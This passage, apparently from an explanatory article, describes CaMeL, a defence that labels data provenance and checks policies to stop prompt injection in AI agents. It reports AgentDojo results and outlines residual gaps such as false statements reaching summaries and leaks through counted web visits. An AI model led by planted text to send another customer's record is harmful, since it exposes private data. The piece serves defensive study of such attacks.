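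Even with that separation, the message could lead the second model to return the name of another customer's payment record, which the program would then fetch and send. CaMeL therefore labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may read it. Before the email goes out, ordinary software checks the labels against a policy. The customer isn't allowed to read the other customer's record, so CaMeL blocks the email or asks the manager to approve it.

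The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks, such as office work and banking, with attacks planted in the data. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks with what they call provable security, compared with 84 per cent for an agent without the defence. Unlike a filter's success rate, this guarantee doesn't depend on how an attacker words the planted text.

But CaMeL's guarantee covers only what the policies specify, and someone has to write and maintain those policies for each tool. CaMeL doesn't stop a false statement in a message from ending up in a summary, because that involves no forbidden action. Data can also leak indirectly. If a program opens a web page once for every unpaid invoice, the page's owner can learn how many there are by counting the visits. Stricter policies also block more legitimate actions, each of which the manager then has to approve.
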